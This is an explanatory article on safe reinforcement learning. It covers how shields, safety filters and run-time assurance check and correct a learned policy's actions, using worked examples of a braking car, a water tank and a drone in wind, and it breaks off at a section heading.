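# Model-free reinforcement learning under model-based safety supervision

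## How a learned policy and a safety supervisor share one control loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes a system, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions it learns a policy, a rule that maps its observations to actions. Agents trained this way have mastered the board game Go, and researchers have applied the method to driving, manufacturing and healthcare. The method does not by itself prevent the agent from choosing a dangerous action during or after training.

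One remedy puts a supervisor between the policy and the machine. The supervisor uses a model of how the machine responds to commands to check each action the policy proposes, and it changes any action that could lead to failure. Computer scientists call the supervisor a shield when they compute it from a model with finitely many states. Control engineers call it a safety filter when positions, speeds and commands vary continuously, and aerospace engineers call the practice run-time assurance. With this design, engineers can argue that the whole system is safe without examining the inside of the policy, which is usually a neural network too large for anyone to analyse. The argument still depends on assumptions, and much of the research on this design concerns what they are and who is responsible for getting them right.

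### Learning without a model

An agent in state s takes an action a, the system moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a car approaching a wall, the state could be its speed and distance from the wall, the action an acceleration, and the reward a small deduction for every second the trip takes.

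Model-free methods improve the policy from such experience alone. Q-learning, one of the best known, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After each step, it moves the old estimate some way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The algorithm never predicts where the car will be half a second from now. This makes it easy to apply to systems nobody can describe well, but it also means that the algorithm has to hit walls to learn about them. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* that without a model, an agent can learn what is safe only by interacting with its environment, so it may violate safety in the early interactions. They give this as one reason why most of the success of reinforcement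 learning in controlling physical systems had come in simulation, where crashes do no damage.

### Why a car that has not crashed may still be unsafe

The supervisor starts from a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the positions beyond the face of the wall, plus the face itself if the designers count a touch as a collision. (The calculations below allow a touch.) The supervisor has to act well before the car reaches that set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on the aerospace version of the design, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time to avoid the wall.

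The useful notion is therefore the safe set: a set of states outside the failure set in which some choice of actions can keep the system forever. For a car that can brake at b metres per second squared the calculation is short. From speed v it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a car moving towards the wall is in the safe set when its distance d satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2b).

Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a spacecraft with one unit of thrust, and they describe collision as inevitable from any state between the boundary and the wall. The boundary depends on the brakes as well as the road. A car with weaker brakes has a smaller safe set in front of the same wall, and a car with no brakes has almost no safe states.

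Such a set is useful to a supervisor because every state in it has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. (Control theorists call such a set control invariant.) So if the system starts in the safe set and the supervisor allows only actions that keep it there, the supervisor will have an action to allow at every step. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state this as the proposition on which all the methods in their survey rely, and prove it in one line by induction. Finding the set is the hard part, and the techniques differ between finite and continuous systems.

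Unlike an alarm, a safety supervisor has to plan ahead, and for that it needs a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shields to reinforcement learning, illustrates this with a car approaching a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, and so long before a monitor that looks only for abnormal conditions could detect one.

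### One time step

A car is 20 m from a wall and moving towards it at 12 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the controller picks a new acceleration every 0.5 s. The car needs 12²/(2 × 5) = 14.4 m to stop, so it is in the safe set with 5.6 m to spare.

At the start of the step, sensors and the software that interprets their readings estimate the state as 20 m and 12 m/s. The policy takes this estimate as input and proposes an acceleration of +2 m/s², perhaps because training rewarded early arrival.

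The supervisor then runs its model forward. After half a second at +2, the car would be moving at 12 + 2 × 0.5 = 13 m/s. It would have covered 6.25 m and have 13.75 m left. From 13 m/s it needs 13²/10 = 16.9 m to stop. The proposed action therefore takes the car out of the safe set, even though the collision is about two seconds away. Full braking from that point would only reduce the impact speed to about 5.6 m/s.

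Since the check fails, the supervisor has to intervene. Krasowski and colleagues sort the ways of doing so into replacement, projection and masking.

Replacement discards the proposal and substitutes another safe action, which need not resemble it. The usual substitute comes from a fallback controller, a simple rule that keeps the system safe when the supervisor overrules the policy. Here the rule is full braking, and the car executes −5 m/s². (Some designers draw the substitute at random from the safe actions instead, which gives the policy more variety to learn from.)

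Projection moves the proposal to the nearest safe action. To find it, the supervisor looks for the acceleration a at which the car would need exactly the distance it has left:

(12 + 0.5a)²/10 = 14 − 0.125a.

The solution is a ≈ −0.30 m/s². Accelerations from −5 to −0.30 m/s² are safe and anything higher is unsafe, so the supervisor changes +2 to about −0.30, which is light braking.

With masking, the supervisor computes the safe actions before the policy chooses and restricts the policy to them. Here the safe range is −5 to about −0.30, so the policy cannot propose +2.

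| Acceleration over the step (m/s²) | Speed after 0.5 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 (the proposal) | 13.00 | 13.75 | 16.90 |
| 0 (coasting) | 12.00 | 14.00 | 14.40 |
| −0.30 (projection) | 11.85 | 14.04 | 14.04 |
| −5 (replacement by full braking) | 9.50 | 14.63 | 9.03 |

Even coasting fails the check by 40 cm. The last two rows are both safe, but they leave different margins. Full braking leaves more than five metres, enough for the supervisor to allow coasting at the next step. The projected action leaves the car on the edge of the safe set, where the supervisor can allow only full braking, all the way to the wall. Projection changes the current proposal the least, and here that uses up the whole margin. An engineer building a real car would add a buffer.

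The three kinds of intervention also require different amounts of computation. Replacement needs only a yes-or-no check on one action and one fallback known to be safe, which is why Krasowski and colleagues regard a fallback controller as the only feasible option when there is too little time to compute the full set of safe actions. Projection must solve a small optimisation problem at every step. It also needs a measure of distance between actions, and there may be no sensible one for actions such as "turn left", "turn right" and "wait". Masking needs the set of safe actions, or a large part of it, before the policy acts. This is simple when there are few actions. Suppose the policy gives the actions −5, −2, 0 and +2 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The mask removes 0 and +2, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum gives −5 a probability of one third and −2 a probability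 of two thirds.

The car now executes the action that the supervisor passed or supplied, and the sensors report a new state and a reward. If the policy is still in training, it learns from this result, but unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the action it proposed may not be the one that earned the reward. Here the policy proposed +2 and the car executed −0.30. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, advise assigning the reward to the executed action, since otherwise the policy associates the good result of gentle braking with a command to accelerate. Krasowski and colleagues point out that this suits some algorithms better than others. "Off-policy" methods can learn from actions that some other rule chose, but "on-policy" methods assume that the current policy chose the actions in their data. For on-policy methods, it may be better to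 record the proposed action, possibly with a penalty because it was unsafe. Under projection, every proposal above −0.30 produces the same motion and, without a penalty, the same reward, so the policy can't distinguish +2 from +1 by their results. This problem, called action aliasing, is one of the main reasons for asking whether supervision makes learning harder.

### What each part does, and what neither part supplies

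The policy optimises performance as measured by the reward, such as speed, comfort or fuel use, and the supervisor is responsible for safety. Hobbs and colleagues give the supervisor two objectives, in order of priority. It must keep the system within its safety constraints and, as far as this allows, keep the executed action close to the one the policy proposed. The supervisor may not evaluate driving performance at all, and it could meet the first objective by keeping the car parked permanently.

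This separation lets engineers retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety analysis, which gets no harder when the policy grows from a thousand parameters to a billion. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn against treating run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the controller it supervises.

Three inputs come from outside both the learned policy and the safety supervisor. The example presented them as facts, as worked examples tend to do.

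The first input was the safety specification, that the car must not go past the wall. Somebody has to write it in a form that a computer can check. Alshiekh and colleagues use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It can express "never jump a red light" as well as rules that depend on earlier events, such as a requirement that a valve, once opened, stay open for at least three seconds. Specifications for driving and robotics often exclude collisions that other parties make unavoidable, as Krasowski and colleagues note, so a car can meet its specification and still be in an accident.

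The supervisor also needed a model, in this case the equations of motion and a braking deceleration of 5 m/s². Such a model can be much cruder than the real system. Alshiekh and colleagues ask only for a coarse abstraction, and a model for avoiding walls does not need to include the temperature or the destination. But it must err on the side of caution. Krasowski and colleagues require a "conformant" model, one whose predictions include everything the real system might do that affects safety, and they state that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no such model exists. A cautious model will also lead the supervisor to block some safe actions. Könighofer and colleagues list as a key point that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model.

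The supervisor also depends on an accurate state estimate. Suppose the range sensor reads 20 m when the wall is really 18 m away. The supervisor still approves −0.30, but after that step the car has about 12 m left and needs 14 m to stop. Könighofer and colleagues note that in a vision system, a shield can ensure that the system never reaches a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the camera software has classified an object correctly. Designers of the automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter had to consider a worse case, in which a failed navigation unit leads the supervisor to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues treat monitoring for such failures as a critical part of the design.

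So the guarantee that the system will not fail, whatever the policy proposes, is conditional. The engineers who wrote the specification, built and validated the model, and chose the sensors are mostly responsible for those conditions, rather than the people who trained the policy. Someone must also ensure that the system starts in the safe set. If it starts outside that set, or a disturbance pushes it out, a safe action is no longer guaranteed to exist, so the designers must decide beforehand whether the system should brake, land, or take the least dangerous action available.

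### Penalties and cost limits

Most research on safety in reinforcement learning uses no supervisor. The simplest alternative is to deduct points for unsafe acts and let the policy learn to avoid them. This needs no model, but a policy that maximises expected return will still act unsafely when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose that braking late gains 1 point per trip but sends the car into the wall once in 2,000 trips, at a penalty of 1,000 points. The expected loss is only half a point per trip, so the best policy brakes late. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points removes the incentive to brake that late, but braking slightly earlier and crashing once in 20,000 trips would still increase the expected return. Krasowski and colleagues add that the problem often begins with a reward function that overlooks some detail, which the policy then exploits, and that even a correct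 reward does not guarantee good behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

Constrained reinforcement learning defines a safety cost separate from the reward, such as 1 for each crash, and looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost does not exceed a limit. Designers therefore don't have to decide how much reward would offset a crash. The method still allows failures, since a policy with a limit of 0.001 per trip may crash an average of once in a thousand trips. A limit of zero would forbid this in the finished policy, but during training a learner without a model must still incur the cost to discover which actions cause it.

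Krasowski and colleagues therefore class both methods as soft constraints, useful where an unsafe action does no great damage. A supervisor that blocks actions can in principle rule out failure from the first step of training. But Könighofer and colleagues also describe probabilistic shields, which allow an action when its estimated risk is below a set threshold, because it may be impossible, for example, to guarantee a drone's safety against everything other drones could do. Designers can also combine methods, and a common arrangement blocks the unsafe action and reduces the policy's reward for proposing it.

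### Where the design came from

The idea of a supervisor that only forbids is older than deep learning. In the 1980s the control theorists Peter Ramadge and W. M. Wonham studied systems, such as factories, that move from state to state through separate events. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), they asked when a supervisor can restrict such a system to a given set of legal event sequences. Their supervisor can disable some events, such as the start of a machine, but cannot prevent others, such as a breakdown. Since disabling everything would often be a trivial solution, they looked for the supervisor that forbids as little as possible, and showed how to compute it. Designers of shields still pursue that aim. Wonham, Cai and Rudie, in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018), recall that the first reactions ranged from indifference to hostility.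 One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal accepted the main paper.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented the Simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way for factories and armed forces to install new control software without fear that an error in it would halt the plant. The usual safeguard of having several computers vote did not help, because new software on a minority of the computers could never change the outcome, and on a majority its bugs would win the vote. They instead ran the new controller alongside a trusted one and judged it by the plant's behaviour. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the later form of this design, in which a decision module switches between a high-performance controller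 that carries no guarantee and a high-assurance controller that may perform poorly. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end, Sha and colleagues invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that control could improve as a result but could not get worse. The argument does not depend on who or what wrote the new software, so a neural network can serve as the new controller.

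The survey by Krasowski and colleagues includes 2014 work by Akametalu and colleagues that already used a computed safe set to overrule a learning controller. The combination became a recognised line of research around 2018, when the shielding work of Alshiekh and colleagues, in circulation since the previous year, appeared in print. Their shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after the agent and correct unsafe ones. In the same year, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently published a related method that relies on a theorem prover. Both methods chose from lists of separate actions. Cheng and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to continuous commands by combining two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms with a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far a state lies inside the safe set and limits how fast an action may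 reduce that margin. Their filter projects the proposed action, making the smallest change that satisfies the limit. It can start with a poor model and improve it with data, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge "a significant assumption", that a valid safe set is already available.

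## Proofs for systems with finitely many states

The safe set of the car approaching a wall can be written in one line of algebra, but most systems have no such formula. If a system has finitely many states, or if engineers can describe it coarsely using finitely many states, a computer can find the safe set by exhaustive search. The search produces both a shield and a proof that the shield works.

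### From a rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Heating costs depend on the water level in a way that the policy has to learn.

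The engineers first write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule for the water level is G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). The rule that a valve stays closed for three seconds after closing is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

and a mirror-image formula covers opening.

A program translates these formulas into an automaton, a machine that reads events one step at a time and stores only what it needs to check the rule. Here it must store whether the valve is open and how long ago it moved. An event that breaks the rule sends the automaton into an error state. This works for safety rules because every violation of one can be detected after finitely many steps.

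The model is a second automaton, which lists how the water level can change in one second under each valve setting. The program pairs the states of the two automata, so each combined state records the water level and the valve's recent history. For the tank, this gives 602 combined states.

The model doesn't specify the exact flows, so the method treats the environment as an opponent in a two-player game. In each round, the controller sets the valve and the environment picks any response that the model allows. The environment wins if the rule automaton ever reaches its error state. An action that is safe against the worst sequence of responses is safe against all of them, so the engineers don't have to estimate any probabilities.

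Once a program has solved this game, the resulting shield enforces two limits that the rule does not state. It prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate, with no outflow, would fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

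### Marking the dangerous states

The program solves the game by working backwards from failure. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a delivery drone in the wind, and a simplified version of their example can be solved by hand. The drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 5 from west to east and rows A to E from south to north. At each step it flies one cell north or east, but the wind may carry it diagonally north-east instead. A building fills cells 5A to 5D. The drone lands safely if it reaches row E.

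The algorithm keeps a list of dangerous states, which at first contains only the building. It then adds each state in which every available action could lead to a state on the list, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add.

The first round adds 4A, 4B and 4C. From 4C, for example, the drone hits the building if it flies east, or if it flies north and the wind blows. The algorithm never adds 4D because flying north from there leads to row E with or without wind. The second round adds 3A and 3B, and the third adds 2A, from which three gusts in a row could carry a northbound drone through 3B and 4C into 5D. The fourth round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. The table gives the safe actions for each remaining cell and the round in which the algorithm marked each of the others.

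| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | landing | landing | landing | landing | landing |
| D | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| C | north, east | north, east | north | round 1 | building |
| B | north, east | north | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| A | north | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 | building |

The unmarked cells form a safe set. Each has at least one action that can lead only to unmarked cells, since otherwise the algorithm would have marked it. They also form the largest safe set, because from any marked cell the wind can force a collision whatever the drone does. Game theorists call this set the winning region. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and its result is the shield. The supervisor looks up the current cell and allows the actions listed for it.

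### What the proof guarantees

If the model contains every response that the real system can make, the shield receives the correct state, and the system starts in the safe set, then the system never violates the rule during training or use, whatever the policy proposes. The engineers have to leave the shield in place after training because, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, even a policy that was penalized for each unsafe proposal may keep making them.

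If the real system does something that the model excludes, that counts as a win for the shield in the game, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The theorem therefore guarantees that the system obeys the rule only until it departs from the model. If a pipe delivers 3 litres per second when the model's limit is 2, and the policy opens the valve at 93 litres, the tank can overflow without contradicting the theorem, and the person who specified that limit is responsible.

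Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. For every action the shield blocks, they construct a system that fits the model and all observations so far, in which the action gives a positive probability of violation whatever the policy does afterwards. So nobody can safely relax the shield without first improving the model.

They computed shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank, each in two seconds or less. In the video game Seaquest, the policy controlled a submarine from raw screen images, while the shield needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The submarine never broke its rules about surfacing. However, the shield took these three values from the game's internal state, not from sensors.

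### Choosing among safe replacements

The proof holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one, so designers can choose the replacement to improve performance. Alshiekh and colleagues let the policy submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In one of their grid worlds, only a learner that listed three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best route.

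Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose the replacement action by its effect on later reward. Their learner extends Q-learning with practice in a simulation of the environment, so it is not strictly model-free. At each step, the shield checks whether the policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, the program copies the learner's Q-values for all nearby states and simulates further steps in which the shield corrects every unsafe action. It updates the copied Q-values from the results, selects the action that now looks best and checks it once more. The safety proof relies only on this last check and on a safe controller supplied in advance, so bad predictions can waste time but can't cause a violation.

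In one test, Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid and then put four obstacles across its route. Without a shield, the agent hit them. With a shield that always substituted "stop", it stood in front of them forever. With a one-step prediction, it found a way round that was on average 6% longer than the shortest route. A two-step prediction cut this to 5% but took about 50% more computing time. Stopping is sometimes the better choice, though. In a second test, a closed gate opened at the third time step, and the agent that had stopped was waiting in front of it.

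The method finds the best safe route only if the simulation is complete, the prediction covers every reachable state, and nothing but the agent moves. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, which is more than half of each grid.

### Accepting a small risk

An absolute shield ignores how likely a disturbance is, so it guards against a gust that comes once a year as strictly as one that comes every minute. If any sensor or motor can fail at any time, there may be no safe set. Probabilistic shields accept a risk of failure up to a threshold ε. They usually count only failures within the next h steps, where h might be the length of a mission, because a failure that is very unlikely at each step becomes almost certain over unlimited time.

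Könighofer and colleagues compute the risk by recursion. Let xₕ(s) be the smallest probability of failure within h steps that any choice of actions can achieve from state s. It is 1 if s is in the failure set. Otherwise x₀(s) = 0 and

xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) xₕ₋₁(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all s′. The shield allows action a in state s if the sum for that action is at most ε.

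Suppose the wind diverts the drone on one move in ten. A drone that flies north from 4C then has a 10% risk of hitting the building. Flying north from 3B leads to 4C one time in ten, so the risk is 1%, and from 2A it is 0.1%. With a threshold of 1% and a horizon of four steps, the shield accepts a drone at 2A, which an absolute shield would treat as unsafe. The shield allows the drone to fly north but not east, because after flying east its risk would be at least 2.6%.

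Each check is correct, but together the checks do not limit the total risk of the flight. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a four-step example. At each step, action A carries no risk and action B fails with a probability of 10%. If the action does not fail, the system moves to the next step. The total risk must not exceed 10%, so a policy that takes B at most once is acceptable. At the first step, the shield calculates that taking B now and A from then on has a total risk of 10%, so it allows B. If the system survives, the shield no longer counts the earlier risk, so it allows B again at each of the remaining steps. A policy that takes B every time fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

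The calculation assumes that the policy will act as safely as possible after the current step, and the shield does nothing to make it do so. Absolute shields avoid the problem only because four risks of zero still add up to zero. (The threshold does have an effect in practice: when Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone, lower thresholds meant fewer collisions.)

A stricter shield could record that the policy has already taken B and block it from then on. Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they forbid actions because of earlier risks that did not materialize. A shield could also block B at every step. This works in the example, where A is always available, but in general a shield this strict can block every action even when safe policies exist. For example, dividing a 10% limit evenly over four steps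 leaves about 2.6% for each. If the safest action at one step carries a 5% risk, the shield blocks every action at that step, although a policy that took this risk and no other would stay within the 10% limit.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves the problem by giving the policy a risk budget. The state includes a number q, the probability of failure the policy is still allowed. With each action, the policy also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed q. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it, so a failed state always receives a budget of 1.

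In the four-step example, the policy starts with a risk budget of q = 0.1. If it takes B, the failed branch uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the entire budget, so it can take only A in the other three steps. If B had a risk of 4% instead, the policy would have (0.1 − 0.04)/0.96 = 0.0625 left after surviving it, which is enough to take B a second time but not a third.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays below the limit for every policy trained this way, and that the best safe policy remains available if the shield uses exact minimum risks. However, the agent's learning problem is larger, because it has to manage a risk budget as well as fly a drone. In their simulations, the shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one in most tasks and much more slowly in two.

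This shield, too, forbids B because of a risk that the system has already survived. Whether that is too strict depends on the purpose of the 10% limit. An operator who has promised that at most one flight in ten will fail must count the risks of the early steps in full.

These calculations need exact probabilities, which engineers seldom have. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a range for each probability from samples and assumes the worst values within those ranges. The safety guarantee then holds with the same confidence as the estimates, which was 95% in the paper's tests. With few samples, the ranges can be so wide that no shield exists, as happened in one version of the game Pacman. But shields that used the most likely value for each probability often missed the required level of safety when samples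 were scarce.

Other researchers replace the safety model with learned estimates of risk. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on the accuracy of its risk estimate, and the theory focuses on environments without randomness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) learn to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. They report considerably safer training in simulated navigation.

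### When the shield cannot see the state

All these shields look up the current state, which a real system may be unable to observe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) have the shield track the belief support, which is the set of all states the system could be in, given its past actions and observations. After each action, the shield computes which states could follow and discards those that do not fit the new observation. It allows an action only if some strategy can still succeed from every belief support that might result.

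Suppose the drone's position sensor fails at 1A and the drone flies north. It is now in 1B or 2B. From 1B it could safely fly east, but from 2B flying east might take it to 3B, which is dangerous. The shield therefore allows only north, and the same reasoning applies at every later step until the drone lands.

Belief supports do not involve probabilities, so errors in the probabilities do not affect the guarantee. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do. If the rule also requires the system to reach a goal, the transitions must match reality exactly, because otherwise the shield could treat the goal as reachable when the only route to it uses a transition that never happens.

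Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks, with 5,000 training episodes each. On average, an unshielded learner broke the rules 3,153 times during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while the shielded learner never did. They also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. Removing it abruptly led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, while phasing it out gradually led to 27 and 5. The safety guarantee no longer holds once the shield is removed, but they suggest phasing it out when the shield is too conservative and a violation would be unfortunate rather than critical.

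A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, and the time needed to decide whether a safe strategy exists can grow exponentially with n, but a few minutes were enough for these six tasks.

### Several agents and goals that lie ahead

One central shield can supervise several drones that share airspace, but its model must cover every combination of their positions. A single drone on a 20 × 20 grid has 400 possible positions, and five drones have about ten trillion combinations. Designers can instead give each drone its own shield, but each shield must then act without knowing what the others will choose. Könighofer and colleagues note that most verification problems in this distributed setting are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Researchers have nevertheless built both central and distributed shields.

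The rule "the drone eventually delivers its package" is different because no finite stretch of flight can violate it. A drone that has been circling for an hour may still deliver. A shield can keep the drone out of states from which delivery is impossible, such as one with too little battery to reach the destination, but this doesn't make the drone deliver. Carr and colleagues prove that the drone will reach its goal if the policy is fair, meaning that the policy tries every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. A policy that gives each allowed action a positive probability is fair.

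This guarantee depends on the people who train the policy as well as those who build the model, and it sets no deadline for reaching the goal. In one of the six tasks, a random policy with a shield reached the goal in only 8% of episodes of at most 100 steps. If nobody can ensure that the policy is fair, the shield has to force some actions, and it is hard to decide when. Forcing them early may interrupt a policy that was about to reach the goal anyway. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shields to a broad class of rules that includes such "eventually" goals.

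### Proofs without a list of states

Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more. Even a model without irrelevant detail can be large. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall ignored the coins in their Pacman experiment and kept the ghost, which still left more than 100,000 states.

A theorem prover avoids the list altogether. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, begin with a proof about a controller and a physical model, both of which they write as formulas. They use differential dynamic logic, which *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes as a language for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. In this logic [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of the system α. For the car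 approaching a wall, the theorem to prove could be

d ≥ v²/(2b) → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0.

If the car starts in the safe set, it will not have passed the wall after any number of rounds of control and motion. The control program in this formula may let the car accelerate at up to A for the next t seconds if d ≥ vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2b). Otherwise, it must make the car brake. The same check ruled out +2 m/s² in the time step worked through earlier. One proof covers every speed, distance and braking strength, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step.

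Fulton and Platzer call their method justified speculative control. The learner may try any action that the verified controller allows, as long as the system behaves as the model predicts. A monitor, generated automatically from the model, checks whether each observed change of state fits the model. If one doesn't, the learner stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to states that the model describes. Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner keeps the safety guarantee while the model fits, and test the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control. A follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), presents a way to revise the model, the control program and the proof together, so that the proof still matches the model in use.

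A monitor can report a mismatch only after it has happened. Suppose the road is icy and the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 5. After half a second of full braking from 12 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 9.5 m/s and the speedometer shows 10.5. The monitor detects the difference at once, but the car now has 14.4 m left and needs 18.4 m to stop.

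## Proofs for continuous physical systems

A program could check every cell of the drone's grid, but a car's distance and speed vary continuously, so a proof has to cover infinitely many states without listing them. Control engineers mainly use three kinds of safety filter for this. Reachability analysis extends the backward search from failure to continuous systems and finds the largest safe set before the system starts. A control barrier function limits how fast an action may reduce the safety margin. A predictive filter checks at every step that the system could still follow a plan that ends in a state known to be safe.

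### Reachability

The designers choose a margin m(s) that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. For the car, the margin is the distance d to the wall. A disturbance e stands for whatever the engineers cannot predict, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a survey of the field, include wind, motor wear and errors in the model itself. If F(s, a, e) is the next state, a recursion gives the safety value:

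V₀(s) = m(s)

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min{ m(s), maxₐ minₑ Vₖ(F(s, a, e)) }.

Vₖ(s) is the smallest margin within k steps if the controller always makes the best choice and the disturbance is always the worst possible. The values typically stop changing after finitely many steps, and the resulting function V(s) covers all future time. The recursion is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Q-learning also uses a Bellman equation, but its values are sums of rewards, while the safety value is the smallest margin over time.

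The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. The filter passes the policy's action if V will be at least zero in the next state under every possible disturbance. Otherwise it executes the action that keeps V highest. This filter is perfect because it blocks every action that leaves the largest safe set and changes no other action. Hsu and colleagues prove that from any state with V(s) ≥ 0 the system never enters the failure set, whatever the policy proposes. The proof assumes that the disturbance stays within its stated range and that the computed values of V are correct.

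For the car, V is the distance left after full braking, d − v²/(2b), which is 5.6 m when d = 20 m, v = 12 m/s and b = 5 m/s². If the brakes deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², depending on the road, the worst case is 4 m/s², and V falls to 2 m. If the engineers also allow for ice, on which the car brakes at 3 m/s², V is −4 m, and the filter should have slowed the car earlier. The proof covers icy roads only if the engineers include them when they choose the range of e.

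The method comes from the study of pursuit. Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, noticed that the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader becomes easier as a question of how close the pursuer can get. A yes-or-no outcome gives a solver nothing to improve gradually, but a distance does. In continuous time the recursion becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation,

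∂V/∂t + maxₐ minₑ ∇V · f(s, a, e) = 0,

where f is the rate at which the state changes. As Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain, this game lets the disturbance respond instantly to every action. As in the drone's game, the guarantee then covers the worst gust for whichever action the controller chooses.

A computer solves the equation on a grid of states, and the method's major weakness is that this grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, six variables need a trillion, and a drone's twelve (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation) need 10²⁴. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. Some systems split into smaller parts that a computer can solve separately. For linear dynamics, Bansal and colleagues describe formulas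 that give the value at a single state without a grid. Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate V, but these networks alone provide no guarantee.

Until recently, engineers computed V once, over minutes or hours, and the filter looked up values during operation. They therefore had to know the wind and the obstacles in advance. Weekly and Bayen (2026) removed this requirement for small systems in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*. On one workstation graphics card, their program solves a pursuit problem with three variables in 9 milliseconds and one with four variables in 16 milliseconds, using a grid of nearly a million points for the latter. A robot can therefore recompute its safe set whenever the wind forecast changes. Computation time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The four-variable grid has only 31 points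 per variable, and adding a fifth variable at that resolution would raise the time to about half a second.

A perfect filter can also give a rough ride because it does nothing until the last moment and then applies the full correction. If the policy proposes +2 at every step, the car brakes fully for one second, accelerates for half a second, and then brakes fully again. Hsu and colleagues call this control chatter.

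### Control barrier functions

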